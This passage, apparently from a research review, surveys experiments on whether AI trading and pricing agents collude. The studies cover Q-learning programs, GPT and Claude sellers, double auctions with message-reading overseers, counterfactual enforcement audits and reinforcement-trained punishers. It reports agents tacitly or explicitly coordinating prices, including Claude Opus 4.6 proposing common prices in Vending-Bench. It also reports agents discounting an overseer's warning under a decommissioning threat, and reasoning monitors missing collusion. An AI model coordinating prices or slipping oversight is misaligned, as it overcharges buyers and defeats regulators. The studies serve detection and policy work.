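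In both cases, the gain shrinks as the number of informed traders grows. To test whether a trader with a better algorithm would exploit the biased ones, Dou and colleagues let the programs choose how quickly they forget old results. The programs tended to settle on cruder settings, even though one that upgraded alone would have earned more. In a real market, however, the owner picks the software and would have good reason to upgrade.

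The conditions for punishment look hard for a betting market to meet. According to the model's formulas, the informed traders' orders in the low-noise experiment were roughly a thousand times as large as a typical random order. Few thin markets have that little random trading, so the learning bias seems more relevant to them than punishment.

Training time is another obstacle, because the programs needed 20 million to 50 billion rounds to settle down. At one decision every 15 minutes, 20 million rounds would take about 570 years, so anyone using such a program would have to train it in a simulation. Yang, in a discussion of *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, doubts that real conditions stay the same long enough to provide the necessary data. He also points out that Q-learning traders have no model of their opponents and can't reason about what a rival will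 do.

Language-model agents differ on both counts, because they are already trained when they start trading and can reason about rivals in words. They might still acquire something like the learning bias through their notes. The prompts in Zhang and colleagues' trial, for example, listed recent losses. An agent that writes "large orders lose money" after one unlucky bet may never place another large order, though nobody has yet shown that this happens.

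### Is it collusion?

In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the commentator Aaron Brown (2025) objects to Dou and colleagues' use of the word "collusion". He argues that colluding means having a secret agreement, usually for a wrongful purpose, while the paper's own abstract rules out any "agreement, communication, or intent".

Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour. Traders collude if they jointly earn more than competitive profits while each could make a short-term gain that would hurt the others. The cartel in the table above meets this definition however it came about. Brown is right that this is not the everyday meaning, though the label does not change how much the people on the other side of the trades lose. His objection is strongest for the learning bias, where the traders' estimates of what large orders earn are simply wrong. It is weaker for the traders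 that punish, since they behave like a human cartel, but without an agreement.

Competition law generally treats collusion as illegal only if there is an agreement, as Lee (2026) notes in *Who Leads and Who Collects*. Two traders who each read the price history and decide to keep their orders small have not made an agreement. Some scholars would therefore define illegal collusion by the scheme of rewards and punishments that keeps prices high.

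Messages between agents would make a collusion case easier to bring, but they also raise problems. In February 2026, the testing company Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to rival agents in Vending-Bench, a simulated business test, and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) uses this example to argue that it may be impossible to ascribe intent in the traditional sense to an agent, and that outsiders may struggle to tell tacit from explicit collusion.

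### Language models that set prices

The best-known evidence on language models comes from *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024). Two GPT-4 agents set prices for similar products, which cost $1 each to make, over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profits from the last 100 rounds, and could leave itself plans and notes. The agents did not know the demand formula, under which the competitive price was $1.47 and the cartel price $1.92.

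The agents were instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperating. The instructions had two versions, each used in 21 runs. One included a warning not to undermine profitability, and the other included a note that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both. They averaged $1.69 with the version that mentioned undercutting. The profitability warning, which most owners would consider harmless, led to substantially higher prices, sometimes above $1.92, and to profits close to those of a cartel.

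Newer models behave similarly. Fish and colleagues repeated the profitability version with GPT-5.2 in February 2026 and found an average price of $1.79 and a median of $1.72. On Dou's scale, where competitive profits score 0 and cartel profits 1, the agents scored about 0.43.

To find out why agents kept prices high, Fish and colleagues restarted the simulation from an early round, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it set its price again. Its price rose by about 4 cents on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. Plans to avoid a price war are one cause of the high prices, though these effects are small compared with the 45-cent gap between the competitive and cartel prices.

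The agents' actual reactions were weak. With the profitability instructions, a 10-cent price cut by one agent was followed by a cut of about 1 cent by its rival in the next round. With the other instructions, the rival's cut was about 0.2 cents. These correlations are consistent with punishment, but forcing one agent to cut its price would test this more directly.

An owner can end up with this behaviour without wanting it. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a user to collude with other sellers, the answer was no. A merchant who relied on that answer could still end up charging collusive prices. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, told a 2026 antitrust conference that "'The model did it' is not compliance", which suggests that prosecutors expect firms to know how their pricing software works.

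### When agents can talk

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, studied a market closer to an exchange, in which both buyers and sellers make offers. Five selling agents valued a lot of metal at $80, and five buying agents valued it at $100. Each agent could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds. In each round, the software matched the highest bids with the lowest asks and set each trade price halfway between the matched bid and ask.

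| Sellers' situation | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages allowed | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages, with an overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages, with pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, with both | $96.16 | $450 |

Sellers who could message each other asked for higher prices, and their prices became increasingly similar, but they did not earn more in total. Lower profit at higher prices means they made fewer trades, here roughly half as many, because they held out. The profit figures are very uncertain, since there were only about ten sessions of each kind.

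The overseer was another agent that read the sellers' messages, and the sellers' instructions warned that they would lose their trading licence if they colluded. This lowered prices, but had almost no effect when the instructions also contained a message from the chief executive threatening to decommission any seller that failed to keep profit margins healthy.

With five buyers and five sellers who can each trade one lot, supply equals demand at any price between $80 and $100. An average of $90.52 is therefore poor evidence of a cartel, although Agrawal and colleagues treat the midpoint, $90, as the competitive price and anything higher as a sign of collusion. The comparisons between conditions are more informative, and they show that messages, oversight and pressure all change how hard agents bargain.

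### What the agents' reasoning reveals

A regulator could try to catch colluding agents by reading the reasoning they write before each decision. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested how well that reasoning matches behaviour. They ran nine models in a pricing game like Fish's with two firms, then ran eight of those models with three firms.

They checked whether the factors an agent mentioned, such as its competitor's price, were the ones that statistically predicted its own prices, and whether an agent that wrote in cooperative terms also priced cooperatively.

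| Model | Share of the cartel gain, two firms | Share of the cartel gain, three firms | Match between stated and actual factors, two firms (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.89 |

The other models all earned profits below the competitive level. GPT-5 described the factors behind its prices most accurately, yet it priced above the competitive level. Sonnet 4.5 colluded most and was second-worst at describing those factors, but its stated intentions matched its pricing best. Across the nine models, there was no clear relationship between how much a model colluded and how accurately it explained its pricing. A monitor that looks for gaps between words and actions would therefore miss collusion that an agent reports honestly.

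The evidence supports Lee and Park's conclusion that monitoring reasoning is not enough on its own. Their subtitle's claim that such monitoring "cannot detect collusion" goes too far, because they acknowledge that a regulator could have recognised coordination by reading the Claude models' reasoning. Their measure of intent is also crude. It counts a price as cooperative only if it is above the rival's previous price, so two firms that hold the same high price count as neutral.

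Reading what agents write can also produce false alarms. In Lee's experiment, DeepSeek agents described their prices as tacit collusion even in runs where they had undercut one another almost to the competitive level. Some Gemini agents described a stable cooperative equilibrium while charging so much that each earned less than half the competitive profit. An agent's description of its strategy is a reason to check its prices and profits, which show whether anyone was overcharged.

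### Whether a mix of models colludes less

In most of these experiments, copies of one model faced each other. Real traders use different models and have different goals and data, so they might find it harder to coordinate. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied these features one at a time in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using a pricing game with agents based on DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
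|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| A patient and an impatient agent | 10% |
| An agent with more market data and one with less | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that is still learning | 8% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller version of the model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
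| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in patience and access to data weakened coordination, as the theory of repeated games predicts. An impatient trader gives little weight to future punishment, and a trader that can't see its rival's past prices doesn't know when to punish. A difference in model size did not help buyers, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed.

Impatience has this effect only when it is explicit. When Fish and colleagues merely told agents that earlier profit is preferable to later profit, prices did not change, and the agents mentioned price wars more often in their plans.

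Lee mixed models from different companies. Four firms, run by cheap versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, competed for 200 rounds, with 20 runs of each combination. Four copies of Claude captured 79% of the cartel gain, four copies of Gemini 72% and four copies of DeepSeek 24%. Four copies of GPT earned less than competitive profits, mostly because prices drifted so high that customers left. Mixed markets captured 31% on average and unmixed ones 40%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

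The particular mix mattered more. Gemini and Claude together captured 92%. With one firm per model, the figure was 2%, which Lee reports as significantly below the unmixed average. After correcting for the seven mixtures tested, neither that result nor any of the others is significant.

Lee's clearest finding is that Gemini agents' high prices benefited their rivals. Every Gemini agent opened at $3.00, well above the cartel price of $2.05, and Gemini agents tended to settle at the highest prices. Their rivals charged a few cents less and took more of the sales. Once prices had settled, Gemini agents responded to a new undercut by lowering their own prices only 22% of the time. Like the cheated partner in the Kyle market, they rarely punished rivals who benefited from their restraint.

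The two studies are compatible, since Keppo and colleagues varied the agents' goals and information, while Lee varied their developer. Their results differ more on how many rivals it takes to restore competition, and no single number is enough for every model. In markets of four, Keppo's agents priced 11% above the competitive level, while Lee's Claude agents priced more than 40% above it.

### From sellers to bettors

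Traders in the Kyle market choose a quantity, whereas sellers choose a price. Fewer experiments have studied quantities, but their results are similar. Lin and colleagues (2024), whose work Lee summarises, had two language-model firms decide how much of each of two goods to produce. Without exchanging messages, each firm withdrew from the good that the other could make more cheaply. *Institutional AI* (2026), by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, built on that market and found that telling agents not to collude did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did. Betting agents could similarly reduce competition by dividing markets, with one trading weather contracts and another trading sport.

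In another experiment by Fish and colleagues, agents also held back as buyers, but this depended almost entirely on one phrase in their instructions. Two GPT-4 agents repeatedly bid for an item that both valued equally, and the higher bidder won and paid its own bid. This is closer to betting, because two agents competing for an underpriced contract are in much the same position. Competition should drive bids up to the full value and leave no profit. When the instructions mentioned that lower bids mean lower payments, agents often bid well below the value and each earned an average of 11.5% of it. The most each could have earned by sharing the item at a price of zero was 50%. When the instructions mentioned that higher bids win more often, profits fell to 0.6%.

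Whether holding back is profitable also depends on how a betting market charges for large orders. In the Kyle market, everyone pays one price, so a trader's last unit raises the price of all the others. Under the LMSR formula, a trader buys the earlier units at lower prices and pays the final price only for the last one. In the earlier market, with b = 100, a starting price of 50% and a true probability of 60%, two traders who push the price all the way to 60% share an expected profit of $2.01. If they stop at 55%, they share only $1.50. Holding back costs them money and leaves the remaining profit for the next trader. The same is true of a taker who works through the waiting offers in an order book. Small orders are profitable there only if uninformed traders keep arriving while the price is still wrong, and most thin markets have few uninformed traders.

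Cheating is also harder to spot and more tempting than in Fish's pricing games. Sellers in those games saw exactly what each rival charged, but a bettor sees trades from addresses that may belong to anyone, mixed with orders from people who know nothing about the arrangement. The sellers' products differed slightly, so a small price cut won only some of the customers, whereas contracts on an exchange are identical and the best offer gets the next order. Newcomers can enter at any time, and the threat of later punishment ends when a contract settles, unless the same agents also meet in other markets.

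Market makers are the bettors most like sellers. They post public prices, they face the same rivals every day, and a wide spread is their equivalent of a high price. They can coordinate simply by not improving on each other's quotes, much as Nasdaq dealers once kept spreads wide through a shared quoting convention. Yang cites work by Colliard, Foucault and Lovo in which Q-learning market makers failed to undercut each other in the Glosten–Milgrom market. Whether language-model agents would behave the same way is an open question.

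## Testing whether agents enforce their coordination

Suppose two sellers both charge a high price. Each may be ready to respond to a price cut by cutting its own price, which would make undercutting unprofitable. Or neither would respond, and either could earn more by undercutting but never tries. Prices and profits look the same in both cases because neither seller cuts its price, so they can't show how the other would have responded.

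Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for enforcement by forcing agents to cheat in a repeated version of the Kyle trading market and in the pricing game that Fish and colleagues used. No language-model agent in the trading market punished cheating unless instructed to, though a few in the pricing game did so without instructions.

### What prices and profits leave open

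Agents that misread their market can score near 1 by accident on the usual index, where 0 is competition and 1 is a cartel. The index can also fail to detect real coordination. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) argues that agents built on the same model can coordinate in ways that no comparison of price levels with a competitive benchmark would reveal.

Measuring how prices move together, as Fish and colleagues did, doesn't establish whether agents enforce their coordination either. A seller that cares only about the current round also lowers its price after a rival's cut, because the cut has taken some of its customers. In this pricing game, such a seller lowers its price by roughly 30% to 45% of the rival's cut. Tran and Yu repeated the protocol with gpt-oss-20b, an openly available OpenAI model, and told it that future profit did not count. Such an agent has no reason to punish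 a rival, yet the statistical link between its price and its rival's last price was 0.21, twice what Fish and colleagues had reported for GPT-4.

### How the audit works

In their main test, Tran and Yu copy a running market, including each agent's history and notes and all future random draws. In the copy, software overrides one agent's decision for one round. Both versions then continue, and any difference in the rival's behaviour comes from the forced move.

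For example, two sellers both charge $1.81, and in the copy one of them cuts its price to $1.63 for one round. If the other seller charges $1.63 in the next round of the copy but still $1.81 in the original, it has matched the full cut, which is a response of 1. Tran and Yu call a response enforcement if it is larger than that of a rival that does not punish and the cheater gains nothing over the following rounds. The rival used for comparison is a seller that maximises its current profit in pricing, and one that doesn't change its orders in trading.

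Language models choose their words partly at random, so the two copies have to use the same random numbers. When nobody cheated, copies of a model on the researchers' own servers made identical decisions 94% to 98% of the time. Copies that ran through OpenAI's service matched only 23% to 45% of the time, which adds noise to the results for OpenAI's models but does not bias them.

The other three parts of the audit help interpret this test. Placebos are agents that can't be colluding, such as a lone trader or an agent whose goal covers only the current round. If placebos produce the same index as the agents under study, the index is not evidence of a cartel.

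Rescaling the market tests whether agents are following rules of thumb. Multiplying every price and cost by ten, as inflation might, leaves the strategic problem unchanged, and so does multiplying the volume of random trading if all orders grow in proportion. The index therefore stays the same in any equilibrium, competitive or collusive. If it changes, the agents are following a rule tied to particular numbers.

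Finally, Tran and Yu checked that the test detects agents known to punish. They told agents based on Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, to hold the cartel price and to answer any cut with one round at the competitive price. These agents' response was 1.72 times the size of the cut, compared with 1.30 times for Q-learning pricing programs. In both cases the cheater lost money.

Traders with instructions to punish also responded, but only if they could see each other's orders. When only the total order flow was visible, the Qwen3-8B traders' response was too small to distinguish from zero, and random orders often set off punishment when nobody had cheated. Punishment is hard to carry out when traders see only the total, as the Kyle market's arithmetic predicts, and it is also hard for researchers to detect.

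### Traders that ignore market depth

In the Kyle market, depth, written s, is the standard deviation of the random orders divided by the standard deviation of the asset's value. A given order moves the price less in a deeper market, so a trader should order in proportion to s.

Now suppose that each of I informed traders ignores depth and always orders b units for every dollar by which the asset's value differs from the public estimate. Together they order I · b units per dollar. The competitive total is √I · s and the cartel total is (I + 1) · s / (2√I). The collusion index measures how far the actual total has moved from the competitive one towards the cartel one:

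Δ = (actual − competitive) / (cartel − competitive)

Substituting the three totals gives

Δ(s) = 2I / (I − 1) · (1 − √I · b / s)

The last column of the table comes from the profit formula for the Kyle market, with price impact fixed at its competitive level. When two traders each order exactly the asset's value, b is 1 and the formula becomes 4 · (1 − 1.414 / s).

| Depth | Competitive total | Cartel total | Actual total | Collusion index | Profit as a multiple of competitive profit |
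|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 2 | −7.31 | −7.5 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.06 | 2 | −1.66 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 2.83 | 2.12 | 2 | 1.17 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 5.66 | 4.24 | 2 | 2.59 | 0.81 |

The traders behave the same way in every row, but they seem to compete fiercely at depth 1 and look like a cartel at depth 2, where they earn almost exactly what a cartel would. Even at depth 2, neither trader is holding back, and neither would notice if the other cheated.

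Tran and Yu found that seven models answering without step-by-step reasoning adjusted their orders too little to market depth. Their elasticities were between 0.03 and 0.34. An elasticity of 1 would mean that a lone trader's orders grew in proportion to depth, so a 10% deeper market would bring 10% larger orders. A lone Qwen3-32B agent ordered 0.78 units per dollar of value at depth 0.5 and 0.83 at depth 2, where the best orders are 0.5 and 2. Telling two of the models how the market maker sets the price barely helped, so lacking this information was not their only problem. Five models that reasoned before answering had elasticities between 0.92 and 1.

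The next table shows what happened when two copies of a model traded against each other. Profits are again multiples of the competitive profit.

| Traders | Index, depth 0.5 | Profit, depth 0.5 | Index, depth 2 | Profit, depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −5.10 | −4.5 | 1.37 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-32B | −4.81 | −6.1 | 1.23 | 0.82 |
| Phi-4 | −2.55 | −1.4 | 1.61 | 0.89 |
| Mistral-7B | −2.03 | −26.2 | 2.55 | −0.92 |
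| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.23 | 0.78 | 2.59 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4-nano with reasoning | 1.21 | 1.03 | 1.39 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

The four open models in the table lost between 1.4 and 26.2 times the competitive profit in the thin market because their orders pushed the price past the asset's value. Qwen3-4B, which ordered most aggressively, lost 178 times that profit. But the size of the losses depends on the market maker. When Tran and Yu let it adjust its price rule to the orders it received, two Qwen3-8B agents in the thin market earned about a third of the competitive profit instead of losing 4.5 times that profit.

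The index can be misleading on its own. At depth 1, Mistral-7B agents scored 1.07, almost exactly the cartel level, while losing 3.8 times the competitive profit. The index measures only how strongly orders follow the value on average, so it misses the losses from erratic orders around that average.

GPT-5.4-nano with reasoning scored above 1 at both depths, so changing depth alone would not have ruled out coordination, but changing the number of rivals did. At depth 2 it ordered 1.88 units per dollar when alone, 0.92 with one rival and 0.91 with two. The competitive orders are 2.00, 1.41 and 1.15. The model apparently halves its order whenever it has a rival, and the halved order happens to be near the cartel amount in a market of two. Its profits were no higher than competitive ones, and its rival did not respond to forced cheating.

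Tran and Yu ran 140 cheating tests on trading agents that had not been told to punish. Two showed a significant response, fewer than the three or so expected by chance. The strongest evidence comes from the 24 tests in which agents could see each other's orders. None was significant, although a typical one would have detected a response less than a fifth as strong as that of the Qwen3-8B agents that had been told to punish. The remaining 116 are weaker evidence, because the audit could not reliably detect even deliberate punishment when only the total was visible.

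### What training teaches traders

The agents so far worked from a prompt, without practice in the market. Reinforcement learning lets a model practise and makes it more likely to repeat choices that earned more. Tran and Yu mainly used GRPO, which runs groups of eight sessions with the same random draws and compares each decision's later profits with the group's average. Decisions that beat the average become more likely. If all eight sessions make the same choice, there is nothing to compare and learning stops.

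Most of the training used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. In self-play at depth 2, it learned to order exactly the asset's value, the rule in the worked example. Its index was 1.18 and its profit was 1.15 times the competitive level. Its rival did not respond to cheating, and cheating gained about a quarter of a round's competitive profit. The model ordered the same amount when trading alone and learned the same rule when training credited only current profit. A separate run at depth 1 also produced this rule, with an index of −1.62. Once every session used the rule, the group comparison provided no incentive to abandon it.

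Training against a rival that punishes had a different result. Tran and Yu programmed a trader to keep to its share of the cartel total and to trade very aggressively for three rounds whenever the model ordered much more than its own share. The model learned to avoid punishment, and by the end of training the rival was punishing it in about 1% of rounds or fewer. Two copies of the trained model then traded close to the cartel level, but neither responded when the other cheated.

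### What training teaches sellers

As in Fish and colleagues' game, each unit costs $1, the competitive price is $1.47 and the cartel price is $1.92. Before training, Qwen3-0.6B typically charged $8.60 and earned 13% of the competitive profit. Tran and Yu trained it against three kinds of rival, then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. The last column gives the gain over nine rounds, divided by one round's competitive profit.

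| Trained against | Price with a copy of itself | Profit as a multiple of competitive profit | Response to a 10% cut | Cheater's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | $1.50 | 1.05 | 0 | −0.08 |
| A rival that copies its last price | $2.00 | 1.50 | 0 | +0.39 |
| A rival that cheats (first of nine runs) | $2.00 | 1.49 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

In self-play, the model learned to add 50 cents to its cost. This is close to the competitive markup of 47 cents, but the model had not worked out the competitive price. When Tran and Yu multiplied all prices and costs by ten, the competitive markup rose to $4.73, yet the model still added about 50 cents, and its profit fell to 11% of the competitive level.

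A tit-for-tat rival copies the model's last price, so undercutting it is profitable for only one round. Against this rival, the model learned to keep its price high. When paired with itself, it charged exactly twice its cost and did not respond to price cuts, so undercutting it was profitable. All three training runs ended this way. Tit-for-tat never cuts its price first, so the model had no practice responding to a cut.

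The cheating rival charged the cartel price for the first two rounds, then cut it by 10% to 25% about half the time. The model learned to match these cuts. Two copies of it charged twice their cost and made practically the same profits as the pair that ignored cuts, which also charged twice its cost, so only a forced cut revealed the difference. When Tran and Yu put one model of each kind in the same market, the test correctly showed which one was enforcing the high price.

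Matching a cheater's price was profitable during training because it won back customers from a cheater that would soon raise its price again. When two copies of the model compete, as they would if rival firms bought the same product, this habit also discourages cheating, although the training did not aim at that.

Training does not reliably produce agents that enforce a high price. In seven of the nine training runs, copies of the same model held a high price and fully matched a 10% cut. The cut lost money in only four of those seven runs, two of them narrowly, and was profitable in the other three. In the remaining two runs, the copies undercut each other until prices were at or below cost. Only the four runs where the cut lost money count as enforcement, and with so few runs, the true share could be anywhere from 14% to 79%. Three of nine pairs of other models trained in the same way enforced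 a high price.

The results are mixed because a 10% cut is close to the break-even point. A seller that cuts its price by 10% from $2.00 gains 0.395 of a round's competitive profit. If the rival copies the cut in the next round while the cheater goes back to $2.00, the cheater loses 0.434. If the two keep swapping prices like this, cheating loses money only for a seller that values a dollar in the next round at more than 91 cents today. In most pairs, smaller cuts were profitable even when the rival matched them, because $2.00 is above the cartel price. Cuts of 20% lost money.

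### Why no model discovered the price war

Tran and Yu had programmed the cheating rival to stop cheating for ten rounds if the model answered a cut with a price at least 10 cents below both the cut and the competitive price. Starting such a price war cost the model 27% of a round's competitive profit. Over a 16-round session, a model that answered every cheat this way would still have earned 5% more than one that matched the rival's cuts.

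No language model learned without help to answer a cheat by starting a war. In each of the nine runs, the model did so between 5 and 23 times in roughly 40,000 answers to a cheat, too rarely for training to reinforce it. Untrained models with up to 32 billion parameters started a war in at most 1.5% of their answers, and the larger Qwen models almost never did. The delay between a war's cost and its benefit does not explain the result, because the training method credited later profits, and a war early in a session would have earned about one round's competitive profit more than matching.

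Copying was much easier to discover by chance than a price war, because the prompt gives the rival's last price, whereas the model has to come up with a war price itself. Tran and Yu added the line "Reference price: 1.34." to the prompt, a price low enough to count as a war against any cheat. Most of the trained models then opened at $1.34, but they did not use it to respond to cheating.

Tran and Yu confirmed that lack of practice was the obstacle by replacing one answer in ten with a price war and training the model as if it had chosen the war itself. In all four runs, the model then started wars of its own, in 30% to 58% of its answers. It didn't learn to start them when the forced wars took place but were left out of the training update. Even so, copies of the model responded to a 10% cut from their usual price with a war in only one of the four runs. In the others, they started wars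 mainly in situations like those in training, such as early in a session or after a cut from the cartel price.

Q-learning programs, which try every price at random, found the war in 49 of 50 runs, but they needed about 30 times as much experience as the language model. With an amount of experience closer to the language model's, they found it in only one of 50 runs. A language model starts with habits that greatly reduce the practice it needs, but they also keep it from trying unfamiliar strategies.

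### GPT-5.2 as a seller and GPT-5.5 as a trader

Among the untrained models, GPT-5.2 came closest to enforcing a cartel. Tran and Yu ran it at high reasoning effort in eight pricing sessions of 100 rounds under Fish and colleagues' protocol. When they forced one GPT-5.2 agent to cut its price by 10%, the other matched the full cut. A seller interested only in current profit would have matched 37% of it. When Tran and Yu removed future profit from the goal, the other agent matched 45% of the cut, and the response disappeared after one round.

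Sellers that were willing to punish did not always earn high profits. Two of the eight sessions settled at cartel-like prices, around $1.81 and $1.87. One settled far above the cartel price, and two settled at low prices. In another, the two sellers charged very different prices, and in the remaining two, prices were still falling at the end. Average profit was 1.14 times the competitive level, but with so few sessions the difference could be due to chance.

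Tran and Yu also rebuilt the $1.81 session and changed only the sentence that stated the goal. The agents kept their price history and their written plans to match cuts. When the goal covered only the current round, they lowered their prices by 40% of a cut, about what a seller maximising its current profit would do. The model therefore followed its own plan only when its goal included future profit. This comparison rests on four forced cuts in a single session.

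GPT-5.5 traded differently. With low reasoning effort, it ordered almost exactly the competitive amount at both depths. It did the same with two rivals, ordering 1.14 units per dollar, close to the theoretical 1.15. It did not respond to cheating, but it wasn't limiting its own orders either, so it had no coordination to enforce.

The difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 may come from the markets as much as from the models, so it does not show that the newer model is less inclined to collude. GPT-5.2 played a game in which it saw every price its rival charged, and it also reasoned at greater length and kept planning files. GPT-5.5 played a different game in which it saw only the total order flow, which makes it hard to tell a rival's restraint from random trading.

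### What agents write and what they do

GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its answers, and it did respond to price cuts. Open models given the researchers' own prompt mentioned them in up to 16% of their answers, but none punished price cuts. In Lee and Park's pricing experiments, too, what agents wrote could differ from what they did. In one three-firm run, the Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents all wrote about both of their competitors, but the data showed only one of the six possible links between one firm's past prices and another's next price.

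While trading, agents wrote almost nothing about punishment. Tran and Yu searched 382,700 notes and reasoning texts from agents that had not been told to punish. They found the word "punish" 48 times, always describing how a large order had fared in the market.

They then let pairs of trading agents send each other a short message every round. About four fifths of the Qwen3-8B messages with something to trade on proposed acting together. But a trading cartel needs its members to trade less, and more than half of the messages proposed trading more, as in "Let's coordinate on buying". With messages and visible orders, the agents' index fell from −1.42 to −6.54, and they lost 15 times the competitive profit. No agent threatened to retaliate if the other traded too much. A monitor that searched for cooperative language would have flagged these agents even though they were causing each other large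 losses.

Lee and Park recommend testing how agents would respond to hypothetical moves by a competitor, but warn that an agent may change its reasoning once it notices the test. Tran and Yu's method reduces this risk because the rival sees only what looks like an ordinary price cut.

### Limits of the evidence

A test that forces an agent to deviate for only one round can miss a more profitable way to cheat. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) studied 1,024 pairs of Q-learning pricing programs, the same kind that Tran and Yu used as known punishers. Cutting the price for one round lost money in 92% of the pairs. They then stopped the programs from learning and calculated the best plan for a cheater that knows exactly how its partner will react, which raised profits by 17.5% on average. The programs also lowered their prices after a rival raised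 its price, and four fifths of the coordination disappeared when they were paired with partners from other training runs. In the authors' view, nobody enforces these high prices, which last only because neither program tries the deviations that would be profitable.

Tran and Yu also found that Q-learning programs react to price rises. The two papers differ mainly in how they define enforcement. Tran and Yu count any response that makes the tested cut unprofitable, so their finding applies only to that cut. For example, small cuts were profitable against most of the language-model pairs that they classed as enforcing. The test would also miss an agent that tolerates a single cut and punishes only repeated ones.

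The trained models had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, and were trained for about 100,000 rounds. Larger models, or models trained for longer, might find strategies that these did not. The training results are also fragile. When Tran and Yu multiplied prices by ten, two of the seven pairs that had kept prices high after training against the cheater no longer did so.

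Both markets leave out much of what a bettor faces, including an order book, positions that build up over time and a contract that settles. In most of the trading experiments the market maker never changed its price rule, so a successful cartel would have taken its profit from the market maker rather than from the people who trade at random.

The audit would be difficult to apply outside the laboratory because nobody can copy a live exchange together with all its traders. Tran and Yu suggest testing deployed agents in a replica of their market or comparing how agents react to cheating across similar markets. Testing in a replica requires access to the agents, but the public trading record does not identify them.

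## Shared mistakes and deliberate price manipulation

Agents can move a price together without enforcing an agreement or even noticing one another. If ten agents run on the same model and read the same question, they tend to make the same mistake, and their orders push the price the same way. A single rich trader can produce an equally wrong price on purpose. In both cases, the price recovers only if a better-informed trader has the money and the incentive to trade against it.

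### Why copies of one model err together

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so two copies can answer the same question differently. But they have the same chance of getting it wrong, and that chance varies from question to question. Suppose a model has misconceptions that affect 30% of questions, and it answers those correctly 7% of the time and the rest 93% of the time. One copy is then right 67% of the time overall. If ten copies vote, their random errors cancel out. The group gets almost every unaffected question right and almost every affected one wrong, so it scores 70%, as would a group of a thousand.

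Researchers measure shared mistakes with the correlation between the errors of two copies of a model. It is 0 if one copy's mistakes don't help predict the other's, and 1 if both fail on exactly the same questions. In this example it is 0.70.

James Begin and colleagues found the same correlation in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*. Ten agents based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, traded against the LMSR formula with b set to 100. Each question had one correct and one incorrect answer, both taken from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The agents took turns in random order for three rounds. On each turn, an agent saw the current price, picked an answer and stated its confidence. If the confidence was higher than the price, software spent a share of the agent's wealth equal to the difference. Agents started with $100 and carried their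 winnings and losses across 50 questions. An agent that has $100 and is 95% confident when the price is 50% spends $45, which moves the price to 68%.

The 0.70 correlation is for pairs of truthful agents in markets that also contained adversaries. In markets with only truthful agents, the correlation was between 0.60 and 0.68. For copies that answered without a market, it was between 0.59 and 0.65, so most of the agreement existed before any agent saw a price. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, describes Federal Reserve experiments in which agents followed the crowd less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. Relying on their own information offers little protection if the same information leads every agent to the same wrong answer.

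### What ten agents are worth

Averaging several estimates helps because their errors partly cancel. Suppose each of N estimates has an error variance of V, and every pair of errors has a correlation of r. The variance of the average is

V / N · (1 + (N − 1) · r)

The average of n independent estimates has a variance of V / n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of forecasters, which is how many independent forecasters the group is worth:

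n = N / (1 + (N − 1) · r)

For ten agents with a correlation of 0.70, the effective number is 10 / 7.3, or about 1.4. Dividing the top and bottom of the general formula, N / (1 + (N − 1)r), by N gives 1 / (r + (1 − r) / N). As N grows, the last term approaches zero, so the effective number approaches 1 / r but never exceeds it.

| Agents | Worth if r = 0.70 | Worth if r = 0.40 | Worth if r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
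| 2 | 1.18 | 1.43 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.37 | 2.17 | 10 |
| 40 | 1.41 | 2.41 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1.43 | 2.50 | 1,000 |

Accuracy in the experiment was consistent with this limit. Markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 truthful agents were right on 66% to 70% of questions, and a single agent was right on 70%. Begin and colleagues say that the ten-agent market, at 67.6%, failed to match the single agent. But the difference is smaller than the margin of error of about five percentage points, and another set of ten-agent markets scored 70.4%. Extra copies brought no measurable gain, but the results are not enough to conclude that they reduced accuracy.

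The formula gives every agent equal weight. In a market, richer agents move the price more, so a group may be worth even less if a few agents hold most of the money.

### Before and after preference training

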